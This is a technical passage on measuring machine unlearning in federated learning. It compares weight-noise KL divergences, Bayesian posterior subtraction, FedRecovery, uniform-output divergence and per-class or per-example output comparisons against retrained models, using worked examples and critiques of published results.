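A single trained model without noise is a distribution with all its probability at one point, and the divergence between two such distributions at different points is infinite. Adding random noise to both models makes the distributions overlap.

Let the unlearned weight have mean a and the retrained weight mean b, both with Gaussian noise of variance s². The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at x is

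( (x − b)² − (x − a)² ) / 2s²

KL divergence is the average of this under the first distribution. There (x − a)² averages s², and (x − b)² averages s² + (a − b)². The two s² terms cancel, leaving

KL = (a − b)² / 2s²

With independent noise of the same size on every weight, the contributions add up to ‖a − b‖² / 2s². The divergence is then the squared weight distance of the previous section, measured in units of the noise. For the three-client example it takes these values:

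| Model compared with the retrained one | Distance | KL, s = 0.5 | KL, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.619 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.019 | 0.0007 | 0.00005 |
| Unlearned, overshooting | 0.619 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

Suppose an observer sees one noisy weight, equally likely to come from the original or the retrained model. The best possible guess about which model it came from is right 73% of the time with s = 0.5 and 56% with s = 2. So the larger noise hides client C's contribution fairly well, even though nobody has removed it.

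The noise also makes the model's predictions worse. Without noise, the original model's average loss on the labels of A and B is 0.693, the same as for any model that always predicts 0.50. With noise, the expected loss rises to 0.72 at s = 0.5 and 1.07 at s = 2.

Moving the weights first requires much less noise. The one-step model reaches a divergence of 0.05 with noise of about 0.06, which adds less than 0.001 to its loss. Golatkar and colleagues likewise recommend bringing the weights closer to the retrained ones, adding noise in the directions where a gap remains, or doing both.

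### What the noise cost in deep networks

Nobody can write down the full distribution of a neural network's trained weights. But training is deterministic once the random seed is fixed (rounding aside), so the evaluator can train with and without the forget data from the same seed, add noise to both sets of weights and compute the divergence with the Gaussian formula. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the average of this divergence over seeds is at least as large as the divergence between the full distributions, so a small average guarantees forgetting, but a large one does not rule it out.

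Their simpler method for deep networks only adds noise to the trained weights, with more noise on weights that matter less for the remaining data. They use the Fisher information to measure how much each weight matters. They tested the method on a small image classifier, removing either 100 images of one class or the whole class from CIFAR-10 and from Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities.

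| Data removed | Test error, retrained | Test error, after noise | Error on remaining data, after noise | Upper bound on the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 10.3% | 14.5% | 4.8% | 3,300 nats |
| Lacuna-10, one class | 18.4% | 21.0% | 3.3% | 13,200 nats |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 14.6% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 33,400 nats |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 21.1% | 23.7% | 2.6% | 458,100 nats |

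The retrained models made no errors on the remaining data, so the noise lowered test accuracy by 2.6 to 5.2 points, and the bounds are still very large. Answering the yes-or-no question of whether training included the forget data takes at most 0.69 nats, so a bound of 3,300 nats doesn't rule out that the model reveals the answer. Other tests gave better evidence of removal. For example, the noisy models took longer to relearn the forget data than models treated with simpler methods. Golatkar and colleagues also computed the bound from a single seed, although the theory calls for an average over several.

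The approach worked much better in a small logistic regression, where they could train 100 times with different seeds and estimate both distributions directly. Less than 1 nat remained after removal.

Retraining moved the weights of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by a distance of 29.37. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 were added to each weight of both the original and retrained models, the KL divergence between them would be 29.37² / (2 × 0.1²), or about 43,000 nats. Reducing this to 1 nat would require a standard deviation of about 21 on every weight, which would make any classifier useless.

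A follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), found that the Fisher-noise method matched the forgetting of the paper's newer method only with high error on both the remaining and the test data.

### Models that are already distributions

In Bayesian learning, training itself produces a distribution over the weights, so a checker can compute a divergence without adding noise. Training starts from a prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, and ends with a posterior, the distribution given the data.

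*Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks* (Gong, Simeone and Kang, 2021) describes a network without a central server, in which clients pass the current distribution of weights from neighbour to neighbour. The distribution is the prior multiplied by one factor per client. Within an exponential family, such as the Gaussian or beta distributions, multiplying factors amounts to adding their natural parameters. A client leaves by subtracting its factor's parameters and passing on the result.

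The three-client example shows why this can be exact. The unknown quantity is the probability of a positive label, with the Beta(2, 2) prior that Gong and colleagues use in their simplest experiment. Each positive label adds 1 to the first parameter and each negative label adds 1 to the second. The three clients have 15 of each in total, so the original posterior is Beta(17, 17). Retraining on A and B, which have 13 positives and 7 negatives, gives Beta(15, 9), and the original posterior's divergence from this is 0.82. When client C subtracts its 2 positives and 8 negatives from the original posterior, the result is also Beta(15, 9), so the divergence falls to zero.

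The guarantee requires the prior and the likelihood (the probability the model gives the data) to match so that the posterior stays in the same family, and the leaving client to subtract the right numbers. In a second experiment with ten clients, the prior and likelihood did not match, and the factors were only approximations. The divergence from the exact posterior on the remaining data still fell to about the level that retraining reached as soon as the leaving client had its turn. But the other clients fitted their approximate factors while the leaving client's was present, so those factors carry some of its influence (knowledge permeation), and subtraction may not reproduce retraining exactly.

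*Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the divergence is exactly zero for a more practical model, in which a large pretrained network stays fixed and the clients train only a linear layer on top. They train it by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. Under Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior depends on the data only through a few sums, so subtracting a client's contribution to them gives the same posterior as retraining without that client. The proof covers the linear layer but not the data used to pretrain the network.

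For full neural networks, the posterior is approximate, so dividing out a client's factor can fail. If the approximate posterior for a weight has precision (one over the variance) 3 and the client's factor has precision 4, dividing subtracts the precisions and leaves −1, but a Gaussian's precision must be positive. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) found such improper posteriors in a synthetic example, and also found that optimization was unstable and strongly sensitive to settings. *Forget-SVGD* (2021) represents the distribution with a set of sample models, called particles, instead of a fixed family such as the Gaussian. *BFU* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) treats erasing data and preserving accuracy as two tasks that share parameters.

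A Bayesian network commonly stores a mean m and a standard deviation s for every weight. For two such networks the divergence is a sum over the weights of

ln(s₂/s₁) + (s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²) / 2s₂² − 1/2

where 1 marks the unlearned and 2 the retrained network. A checker can also report the Euclidean distance between the means, but the two measures may rank methods differently. A difference of 0.1 between two means adds 0.005 nats if both standard deviations are 1, and 50 nats if both are 0.01.

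These standard deviations measure how uncertain the weights are given the data, not how much the result changes between training runs. Retraining a Bayesian network with another seed may give different means, so, as with weight distance, its divergence needs to be compared with the divergence between retrained models.

### FedRecovery: noise calibrated to a bound

*FedRecovery* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from an ordinary federated model and adds noise chosen so that the result meets the ε and δ definition of forgetting from the first section. The server does not need a retrained model or further work from the clients, but it must have stored every client's gradient from every round.

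Zhang (2024), in *Differential privacy and game theory in cybersecurity*, a thesis that includes the method, sets out the steps:

1. For each round, the server computes how far the leaving client shifted the average update.
2. It subtracts a weighted average of these shifts from the final weights, giving more weight to rounds with a large overall gradient.
3. It calculates an upper bound d on the distance between the models trained with and without the client.
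4. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of

s = d / ( √2 · ( √(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ) ) )

This formula is equivalent to ε = K + 2√(K · ln(1/δ)), where K = d²/2s² is the Gaussian KL divergence at distance d. For the three-client distance of 0.619, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise s is about 3.0, nearly five times the retrained weight.

The subtraction in the second step removes only about one round's worth of the client's influence, however long training lasted, because the weights of the rounds add up to one. In the three-client example, each round's shift is −0.15, so the correction moves the original model only to 0.15, still 0.469 short of the retrained model. Zhang proves that the correction does not increase the upper bound, but sets the noise using the bound from before the correction. The server would therefore add the same noise without the correction, so the guarantee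 comes entirely from the noise.

The guarantee covers non-convex losses, but each client's gradient must change smoothly with the weights, and stochastic gradients must have an average squared size below a limit. With stochastic gradients, the proof bounds only the expected distance, whereas the noise formula requires a bound on the distance itself. The bound also depends on how far the weights would have moved from their starting point in training without the client, which the server cannot observe. Zhang therefore starts from pretrained models, where that distance should be small. The retrained model must also receive the same noise, so the reference is noisy and may be much less accurate than an ordinarily retrained model.

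In tests with ten clients, FedRecovery took less than two seconds on CIFAR-10, while retraining took about 41 minutes. Its model was less accurate than the retrained one, with 71.2% against 84.9% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% against 97.4% on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

On MNIST, raising the privacy setting ε from 1 to 5 raised accuracy from around 20% to around 90%. But at ε = 5, the definition allows some sets of models to be about 148 (e⁵) times as likely under one procedure as under the other. An attack that tried to recognize the client's data did little better than chance against FedRecovery's models, as it did against retrained ones. This result covers only one attack, and much of the protection against stronger ones disappears at ε = 5.

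### Estimating the divergence from a few runs

Without a formula for the distributions, the checker has to estimate them from trained models. Thudi and colleagues point out that this means retraining many times, and each compute-heavy run supplies only one sample. For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a full Gaussian fit would require estimating about 63 trillion variances and covariances. Even a hundred retrained models are too few to determine them, so any practical estimate has to assume a simple form, such as independent weights.

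A Gaussian also describes only one neighbourhood of the weight space. This was reasonable in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, because pretraining kept the original and retrained models close together, with an almost flat loss along the line between them. But independent runs can end in separate basins, partly because of permutation symmetry. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them would then be centred on weights that no run produces.

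The paired formula also fails on such runs. The two retrained models of Wei and colleagues were 141.913 apart, for which the formula gives about a million nats when the noise is 0.1 per weight. The true divergence between their distributions is zero, because both models came from the same retraining procedure.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions whenever their spreads differ. If the unlearned weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, the retrained weight has one of 2, and their means are 0.619 apart, the divergence is 0.97 from unlearned to retrained and 6.88 from retrained to unlearned. The first value is small because retraining often produces weights like the unlearned ones, while the second is large because retraining also produces many weights that the removal method almost never does. A removal method whose results vary too little will therefore look much better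 in the first direction, which is the one Golatkar and colleagues use.

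## Measuring how close the outputs are to a uniform guess

Gao and colleagues propose a check that a leaving client can run without a retrained model, using only the shared model and its own data. The check, called uniform-output divergence, measures how far the predicted class probabilities on the forget data are from equal probabilities for all classes. They reason that a model that has forgotten the client cannot make meaningful predictions on its data, so the divergence should be low or even zero.

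### Computing the divergence

The client first runs the model on each of its examples and records the predicted probabilities p₁ to p_C for the C classes. These come from the softmax function, the last step of most classifiers, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For each example the client then computes the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class the probability 1/C:

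KL(p‖u) = Σ_c p_c · ln( p_c / (1/C) )

The result is the average over all the examples. Gao and colleagues compute it either on the client's whole dataset or only on markers, which are examples or planted signals chosen because they should make forgetting easy to see.

Dividing by 1/C is the same as multiplying by C, so the logarithm splits into two parts:

KL(p‖u) = ln C + Σ_c p_c · ln p_c = ln C − H(p)

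Here H(p) is the entropy of the prediction. It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one class and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. The divergence therefore ranges from zero for a uniform guess to ln C for complete certainty. The survey *Federated Unlearning* by Romandini and colleagues lists its range as zero to infinity, which is true of KL divergences in general but not of this one.

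The true label does not appear anywhere in the formula. For a photograph of a cat and a model with ten classes, some possible predictions compare as follows:

| Prediction | Uniform-output divergence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 0.91, every other class 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| Dog 0.91, every other class 0.01 | 1.80 | 4.61 |
| Cat 0.50, dog 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Every class 0.10 | 0 | 2.30 |

The first two predictions have the same divergence although one is right and the other badly wrong. What the measure captures is confidence.

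The client calculates the divergence for each image before averaging, and this order also matters. If a model with two classes is certain that one image shows a cat and another shows a dog, each prediction has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, and so does their average. Averaging the two predictions first gives (0.5, 0.5), which has a divergence of zero. If a client with a balanced mixture of classes averaged the predictions first, it could get a value near zero even from a model that recognises all its images.

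Since the maximum entropy depends on the number of classes, C, raw values from different tasks are not comparable. Dividing by ln C puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Published values above the maximum

The upper limit makes it easy to check published figures. Gao and colleagues report the divergence on the leaving client's data for four datasets. They measured it at the leaving round and at the end of training, both when the client stayed in the federation and when it left without its contribution being removed. The maxima below follow from the number of classes in each dataset.

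| Dataset | Classes | Maximum in nats | Maximum in bits | Reported values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 6.75 to 8.47 |
| Speech commands | 10 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 2.08 to 2.46 |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 0.31 to 1.12 |
| Faces | 20 | 3.00 | 4.32 | 3.03 to 3.99 |

With natural logarithms, every dataset has at least one value above the limit. Using base 2 would bring the speech, X-ray and face values within the limit. But even with base 2, the CIFAR-10 values are more than twice the limit, so the averaged formula as printed cannot have produced them.

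The 2022 paper does not explain the excess. One possibility is that the code computed the divergence in the opposite direction, from the uniform distribution to the prediction:

KL(u‖p) = −ln C − (1/C) · Σ_c ln p_c

This version grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. A value of 8.31, one of the CIFAR-10 figures, would result if the model put nearly all the probability on one class and about 8 in a million on each of the other nine, which is plausible for a well-trained classifier. The mistake would also be easy to make. Gao and colleagues used PyTorch, whose built-in KL function takes the model's log-probabilities first and the reference distribution second, and returns the divergence from the reference to the model.

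Summing over examples instead of averaging seems a less likely explanation, because each CIFAR-10 client held 500 training images, and confident predictions on all of them would add up to around 1,000 nats. Using raw scores without the softmax step could also give values above the limit, but the result would no longer be a KL divergence.

The CIFAR-10 losses are also too low for the reported accuracies. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.693. With an accuracy of 87% on the client's data, the average loss must be at least 0.13 × 0.693 = 0.09, but the reported loss is 0.08. The other three CIFAR-10 losses are also below the minimum for their accuracies, while none of the losses for the other datasets are. Reversing the KL divergence would not explain this, so something else about the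 CIFAR-10 evaluation was probably unusual too.

Gao and colleagues published a journal version in 2024 and describe their software as open source. Anyone who wants to reuse the numbers should first check the formula in the journal version and in the code. Comparisons within one dataset may still be sound if every value was calculated the same way, but a threshold taken from these figures would be meaningless for a client that uses the printed formula.

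After the client had left with no removal, the divergence on its data rose on all four datasets between the leaving round and the end of training, for example from 6.92 to 8.47 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.66 to 0.99 on the X-rays. Further training on the other clients' data probably made the model better at the task and more confident about everything, including the departed client's images. Its accuracy on those images also rose on all four datasets. The higher divergence therefore probably doesn't mean that the model remembered the client better the longer it had been gone.

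### Why zero is the wrong target

If other clients hold similar data, a model that has never seen the leaving client will still make confident predictions on its examples. In the three-client example, the model gives every example the same probability of a positive, so the average divergence is just the divergence of that one prediction. For the retrained model it is

0.65 · ln(0.65 / 0.5) + 0.35 · ln(0.35 / 0.5) ≈ 0.046

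| Model | Predicted probability of a positive | Uniform-output divergence | Difference from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0 | −0.046 |
| Retrained | 0.65 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.646 | 0.043 | −0.003 |
| Unlearned, overshooting | 0.775 | 0.160 | +0.115 |

The original model still contains client C's contribution, yet it scores zero because C's mostly negative labels kept its outputs at a uniform guess. Removing C makes the model more confident, which a checker who aims for zero would count as a failure to forget.

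The example is artificial, but the outputs of the survey's retrained model were very unlikely to be close to uniform either, since it classified 76.80% of the forget data correctly. The same goes for the models that Golatkar and colleagues retrained without 100 images of one class. These models still classified 84.7% of the removed celebrity photographs and 80.7% of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly.

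Some researchers nevertheless equate forgetting with uniform outputs. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) deals with vertical federated learning, in which clients hold different features of the same people or objects, as when a bank and a shop have records of the same customers. It argues that misclassifying the removed examples is not enough, and that true forgetting requires maximum uncertainty. Its removal method therefore rewards high entropy and penalizes the KL divergence from uniform. By the identity above, these terms are equivalent up to a constant, so using both only gives the same objective more weight. *WSS-CL* (2025), a removal method for image classifiers, also trains the outputs on the forget data towards equal probabilities.

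A rise in errors on a removed client's data does not alone show that the client's influence is gone. A model that reliably labels the client's cats as dogs has learned something about those cats. But a model can forget the client and still tell the classes apart, as a model retrained without that client usually can. To be uncertain about the client's cats but not about other cats, the unlearned model would have to recognise which cats were the client's.

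A value near zero does not guarantee that the information is gone, either. Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a raw score of 9 and every other class a score of 0. After softmax, the correct class has a probability of 0.999, and the divergence is 2.29. Dividing all the scores by 100 reduces that probability to 0.108 and the divergence to about 0.0004. The correct class still has the highest score, so accuracy is unchanged, and anyone with access to the scores can multiply them by 100 to recover the original probabilities.

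Golatkar and colleagues trained models further with random labels on the forget data, which pushes the predictions towards chance. In their relearning test, these models relearned the data very quickly, which suggests that most of the information was still in the weights.

### Using the retrained model's value as the target

The obvious remedy is to keep the same measure but compare the unlearned model's divergence with the retrained model's. On the three-client example, this ranks the models correctly, with the one-step model closest to the retrained one, followed by the original and then the overshooting model.

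Researchers already report accuracy relative to a retrained model. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), for instance, reports a ratio of about 0.9 for its unlearned models. For the divergence, a plain difference is safer than a ratio, because the ratio becomes unstable when the retrained model's divergence is close to zero.

Romandini and colleagues used a retrained reference to study natural forgetting, the fading of a client's influence when it simply stops taking part. They divided CIFAR-100 among 500 clients, about 100 images each. In each of 100 rounds, 20 clients (4%) trained the same pretrained vision transformer as in the survey's other experiments. One client was available only for the first 50 rounds, so it would take part about twice on average. A second federation trained without that client from the start. After every round, the researchers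 measured both models' divergence from uniform on the client's training images.

When the data were evenly distributed, the first model remained more confident than the second on the departed client's images in every round until training ended, 50 rounds after the client left. It was also more accurate on them and had a lower loss. So ordinary training did not remove the influence of a client that had 0.2% of the training data and had probably contributed only a few times.

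The result was different with uneven data, where each client's mixture of classes was heavily skewed. Within a few rounds of the client's departure, Romandini and colleagues could see no appreciable difference between the two models. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on different data. If each round's participants hold a different mixture of classes, the model shifts towards that mixture and overwrites what it learned from earlier clients. With even data, successive rounds change the model in similar ways, so less is overwritten.

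In the survey's 100-client experiment on the same images, skewed data produced the larger gap in accuracy while the client was still part of the federation (27 percentage points, against 10 for evenly distributed data). Skewed data can therefore leave a strong trace that soon disappears, while evenly distributed data can leave a weaker one that lasts. A check made one round after a client leaves could easily give the opposite result to one made 20 rounds later.

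The survey plots only one pair of training runs for each setting. The persistent gap on even data is still fairly convincing because it also appears in accuracy and loss. However, the 50 rounds are not independent observations, since each starts from the previous round's model. The result on uneven data is weaker because skewed participation usually makes a federated model fluctuate from round to round, which could hide a small remaining trace of the client.

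Gao and colleagues also studied natural forgetting, but they compared the model after a client had left with one trained with the client until the end. The divergences differed by 0.17 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and by at most 0.78 on the other datasets, and they concluded that the model still retained information about the client. The comparison doesn't quite support this. If one client among a hundred barely affects the model, the divergences will be close whether or not any of that information remains. The direction of the difference was also inconsistent. At the end of training, the model the client had left was more confident on two datasets and less confident on the other two. Only a comparison with a model that never included the client, as in the survey, can show whether anything is left to forget.

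Using a retrained model as the reference gives up the measure's main practical advantage. However, a client can get an approximate target without retraining if it keeps some of its examples out of training from the beginning. A retrained model has seen neither these held-back examples nor the forget data, so its average divergence should be about the same on both if the client split them at random. The same should then be true of the unlearned model. Higher confidence on the forget data suggests that a trace of it remains, and lower confidence suggests that the removal went too far. General test images can replace the held-back examples if they resemble the client's data closely enough. The comparison does not detect damage to the whole model, since a model that guesses uniformly on every input also has equal averages. The client should therefore also check the model's accuracy on the held-back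 examples.

A model's average divergence can match the correct target even when its predictions differ from those of the retrained model. In the three-client example, a model that predicted a positive with probability 0.35 would have the same divergence as the retrained model, 0.046, but would lean towards the opposite answer. In a ten-class task, an average of 1.15 could come from moderately confident predictions on every image, or from certainty on half of them and uniform guesses on the rest. Plotting the distribution of the divergences would distinguish the two ten-class cases, but detecting the reversed prediction requires comparing the predictions class by class.

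### How uniform outputs can expose the forgotten data

Golatkar and colleagues use the term "Streisand effect" for removal methods that make the forgotten data easier to notice. The name comes from the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit to have an aerial photograph of her house taken off a website brought the picture far more viewers.

They plotted the entropy of the models' predictions on the remaining data, the forget data and test images. The original model was as confident on the forget data as on the rest of its training data, while the retrained model was less confident on the forget data. After further training with random labels, the entropies on the forget data clustered around the value for a uniform guess, unlike the retrained model's. The two methods that add noise to the weights came closer to the retrained model's distribution.

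An attacker can exploit such a cluster without knowing anything about the weights. Suppose a removal method has pushed the divergence on a client's 500 images below 0.05, and the attacker has these images mixed with 10,000 others. If only 10 of the others fall below 0.05, the attacker can select every image under that value and be right about 500 of 510, or 98%. The original model would have made confident predictions on the client's images, but also on most of the others, so confidence is a much weaker clue. For a patient whose hospital has left a federation, this kind of removal could be worse than none, since an insurer with a list of names and scans could work out who was a patient there.

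*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) notes more generally that any large discrepancy between the unlearned and the retrained model can reveal the forgotten samples. Too much confidence on the forget data would also be a clue. Uniform outputs differ in that the removal method is designed to create the discrepancy, and a checker who aims for zero distance from uniform will reward it.

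The discrepancy can also appear inside the network. *RULER* (2026), which verifies forgetting from a model's internal representations of the data, tested a method called Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget data and uses the true labels to preserve its performance on everything else. The resulting models passed the output checks at all three forget-set sizes. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, Bad Teacher left the forgotten records further from the remaining data in the network's internal representation than any of four other approximate methods did. The experiment, which used a single random seed for the removal, suggests that somebody with access to the weights might be able to find the forgotten records even when the outputs look normal.

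Testing for the Streisand effect requires comparing confidence as well as predicted classes. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (2024) removed randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and compared the confusion matrices for the forget data and the test data. A confusion matrix counts how many images of each true class the model assigns to each predicted class. The matrices looked alike, and the paper concludes that its method gives no extra hint about the forget data. However, a confusion matrix records only the top class of each prediction. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.108 and the others slightly less would have the same matrix as one that gave it 0.999, so the bunched entropies that Golatkar and colleagues found could go unnoticed. Plotting the divergences for the forget data and the test data on the same axes would show this bunching.

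### When near-uniform output is a sensible aim

Uniform output is a reasonable target when the goal is to disable a capability and nobody needs to hide the change. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) trains language models towards uniform predictions over their whole vocabulary on the inputs they are meant to forget, so that they answer with gibberish. To check an answer, it generates 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), samples 32 positions and averages the KL divergence from uniform over them. It then takes the absolute difference between that average and log V, where V is the vocabulary size. This difference is the average entropy, by the identity at the beginning of this section.

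The entropy threshold is 5.0, which with natural logarithms is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 148 tokens. A uniform choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have an entropy of 11.5. The test therefore accepts output far from uniform, but the answers it counted as forgotten were almost always gibberish, and other thresholds made almost no difference to how often attacks on the model succeeded. Gibberish reveals which subjects are off limits (the Streisand effect), but this does little harm here because a refusal to answer would reveal them just as plainly.

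A model retrained without a whole class does not guess uniformly on that class either. A network that has never seen the label "cat" gives it almost no probability. Even if it spreads its predictions evenly over the other nine classes, its divergence from a uniform guess is ln(10/9), or 0.105. In practice it may confidently classify most cats as dogs. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, models retrained without a class misclassified all of its images, while training with random labels led to errors on 90.2% of them for the celebrity photographs and 88.1% for CIFAR-10, close to the 90% expected from uniform guessing among ten classes.

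For client removal, a divergence of zero is the right target only if nothing in the remaining data favors one class over another. This would be true if the client had tossed a coin to label patterns that appear nowhere else, although even then a neural network may make unjustifiably confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Most markers do not meet this condition. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor, a small pattern that the client adds to its images to make the model predict a class of the client's choice. By their definition, a model that has forgotten the backdoor should ignore the pattern and predict the image's correct class. An ordinary retrained classifier will often do that with high confidence, in which case its uniform-output divergence on the marked images will be close to the maximum.

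## Comparing outputs with those of a retrained model

A model can match the retrained model's average confidence and still give different answers. A checker who has both models can compare their answers directly, class by class or example by example. The class-by-class version comes from *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which used it to test a method for removing a whole class from a federated image classifier.

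The method works on channels, filters inside the network that each respond to certain visual features. The clients run their images through the model and send the server each channel's average response to each class. The server then scores how specific each channel is to the unwanted class, using a formula from text analysis that finds the words most typical of a document. It deletes the highest-scoring channels, and the clients train the remaining network on the other classes for a while. On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of which 25 took part in each round, this was about 8 to 11 times as fast as retraining.

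### Per-class accuracy divergence

After the removal, neither the unlearned nor the retrained models classified any test image of the removed class correctly. An average over the other nine classes could hide damage to one of them, for instance if the deleted channels also helped the model to recognise dogs. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the accuracies of the two models class by class and calculated a KL divergence between them.

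Accuracies by class do not add up to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. The obvious remedy is to divide each accuracy a_c by the sum of all of them:

q_c = a_c / Σ_k a_k

The per-class accuracy divergence is then the KL divergence between the unlearned model's shares q and the retrained model's. The paper gives neither a formula for this step nor the order of the two models. It reports divergences between 0.00000258 and 0.00000527 for three networks after removing one or two classes, and class accuracies that differ by at most 0.59 percentage points.

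These values are consistent with division by the sum. If nine classes have accuracies near 86% and the two models typically differ by 0.2 points on each, in both directions, the divergence is about 0.0000027. One pair of models differed by 0.07 points on average over the nine classes. Without normalisation, that difference alone would contribute about 0.006, more than 2,000 times the reported figure.

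Values this small look more impressive than they are, because the divergence grows with the square of the differences when they are small. If one of nine equally accurate classes lost half its accuracy and the others lost none, the divergence would be only 0.016.

The order of the models in the divergence matters most when forgetting fails. Wang and colleagues also tried an older method that adds noise to the weights. In one setting, it left the model with 22.47% accuracy on the removed class and 80.00% on the rest. A retrained model scores zero on the removed class, so the divergence from unlearned to retrained is infinite. The divergence from retrained to unlearned is only about 0.03 if the remaining classes keep the same proportions.

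### What the class accuracies miss

Normalising discards the overall level of accuracy. Suppose a retrained model has accuracies of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on four classes, and an unlearned model has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each set by its sum (2 and 1) gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for both, so the divergence is zero even though the unlearned model is only half as accurate on every class. Reporting the largest difference in class accuracy, here 40 points, alongside the divergence shows this gap.

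A checker would also want to catch a model that gives every image of a removed class the same wrong label, for example by labelling every cat a dog. Comparing class accuracies can't detect this if accuracy means the share of a class's own images that the model labels correctly. The accuracy on cats is zero whether the model labels them all as dogs or spreads them over nine classes, and the accuracy on dogs depends only on pictures of dogs. The checker has to count the labels the model gives to cats and compare the counts with the retrained model's. A retrained model may also label most cats as dogs, so a concentration on one class is not in itself a fault.

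Class accuracies give very little information about whether a model has forgotten a departing client. The survey *Federated Unlearning* assigns this measure only to class removal, and its experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests why. Test accuracy was almost the same with and without the client, so a method that did nothing might well pass a comparison of class accuracies on test images.

If the comparison uses the client's own 500 images instead, each of the 100 classes has only about five. One image then changes a class's accuracy by 20 points, and the divergence can become infinite if the retrained model misclassifies all five images in even one class.

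### Comparing predictions example by example

The alternative is to run the retrained and unlearned models on the same examples and compare their full lists of class probabilities, r and u respectively. The checker computes the KL divergence KL(r‖u) for each example and averages the results. This detects the reversed prediction that the uniform-output divergence missed. If the retrained model gives a positive example a probability of 0.65 and another model gives it 0.35, the divergence between them is 0.186.

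The KL divergence can become very large because of a few examples. If the retrained model divides its probability equally between two classes and the unlearned model gives one of them 0.001, the divergence is 2.8. If the unlearned model gives that class 0.000001 instead, the divergence rises to 6.2, although in practice both models have simply ruled the class out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is less sensitive to such cases. It compares each list with their average, m = (r + u)/2:

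JS(r, u) = ½ KL(r‖m) + ½ KL(u‖m)

In the same two cases it is 0.212 and 0.216. It doesn't depend on the order of the models and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, the limit given in *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for testing removal methods. A reported value of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous unless the paper names the base.

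Andreou and colleagues include two simpler comparisons as well. Output distance is the Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities. They square it for each example, average the squares and take the root:

distance = √( average over examples of Σ_c (r_c − u_c)² )

The average Euclidean distance between the two models' predicted probabilities ranges from zero to √2, about 1.41, which it reaches when the models are certain of different classes on every example. Other papers add up the absolute differences instead, which gives a maximum of 2. Label agreement is the share of examples on which both models rank the same class first, whether or not that class is correct.

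On the three-client example the measures come out as follows:

| Model compared with the retrained one | KL(r‖u) | Jensen-Shannon (natural logarithm) | Output distance | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 0.012 | 0.21 | Undefined (tie) |
| Unlearned, one step | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.006 | 100% |
| Unlearned, overshooting | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 100% |

The three measures that use probabilities all put the one-step model far closer to the retrained model than the other two models are. Label agreement cannot separate the one-step model from the overshooting one, because both predict a positive for every example, as the retrained model does. Accuracies by class cannot separate them here either. Label agreement is still useful when a service returns only labels. It is also limited by accuracy, since two models whose accuracies on a set of examples differ by 15 points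 must disagree on at least 15% of them.

Two models with equal accuracy can have very different outputs. Andreou and colleagues removed one celebrity at a time from a centrally trained face classifier with 105 identities. The table shows results for the vision transformer they tested, measured on test photographs of the removed person and averaged over five celebrities and ten training seeds.

| Removal method | Accuracy minus the retrained model's, in points | Output distance from the retrained model |
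|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Selective synaptic dampening (weakens weights tied to the forget data) | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| The same without using the loss | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 17.90 | 0.48 |
| UNSIR (impairs the model, then repairs it) | 35.52 | 0.61 |

Neither accuracy on the removed person's photographs nor output distance is sufficient alone for comparing a model with a retrained one. Three methods match the retrained model's accuracy of zero, but their output distances from it range from 0.42 to 0.81, with the random-label models furthest away. Bad Teacher still recognised the person in 17.9% of the photographs, yet its distance was the same as that of a method that never did.

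None of the distances is close to zero either, but that may not reflect a flaw in the methods. Nothing in the remaining data determines which of 104 other people an unfamiliar face should resemble, so two retrained models could also differ somewhat. The paper doesn't compare two retrained models, and a checker would need that comparison to judge whether 0.42 is good or bad. The next section covers how to test a difference against ordinary retraining variation.

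### Which examples to compare

Two models can look identical on one set of examples and different on another. A trace of the client is most likely to show on the forget data. A difference on the remaining data suggests that the removal damaged something the model should have kept, and test data indicate how the models compare on new inputs.

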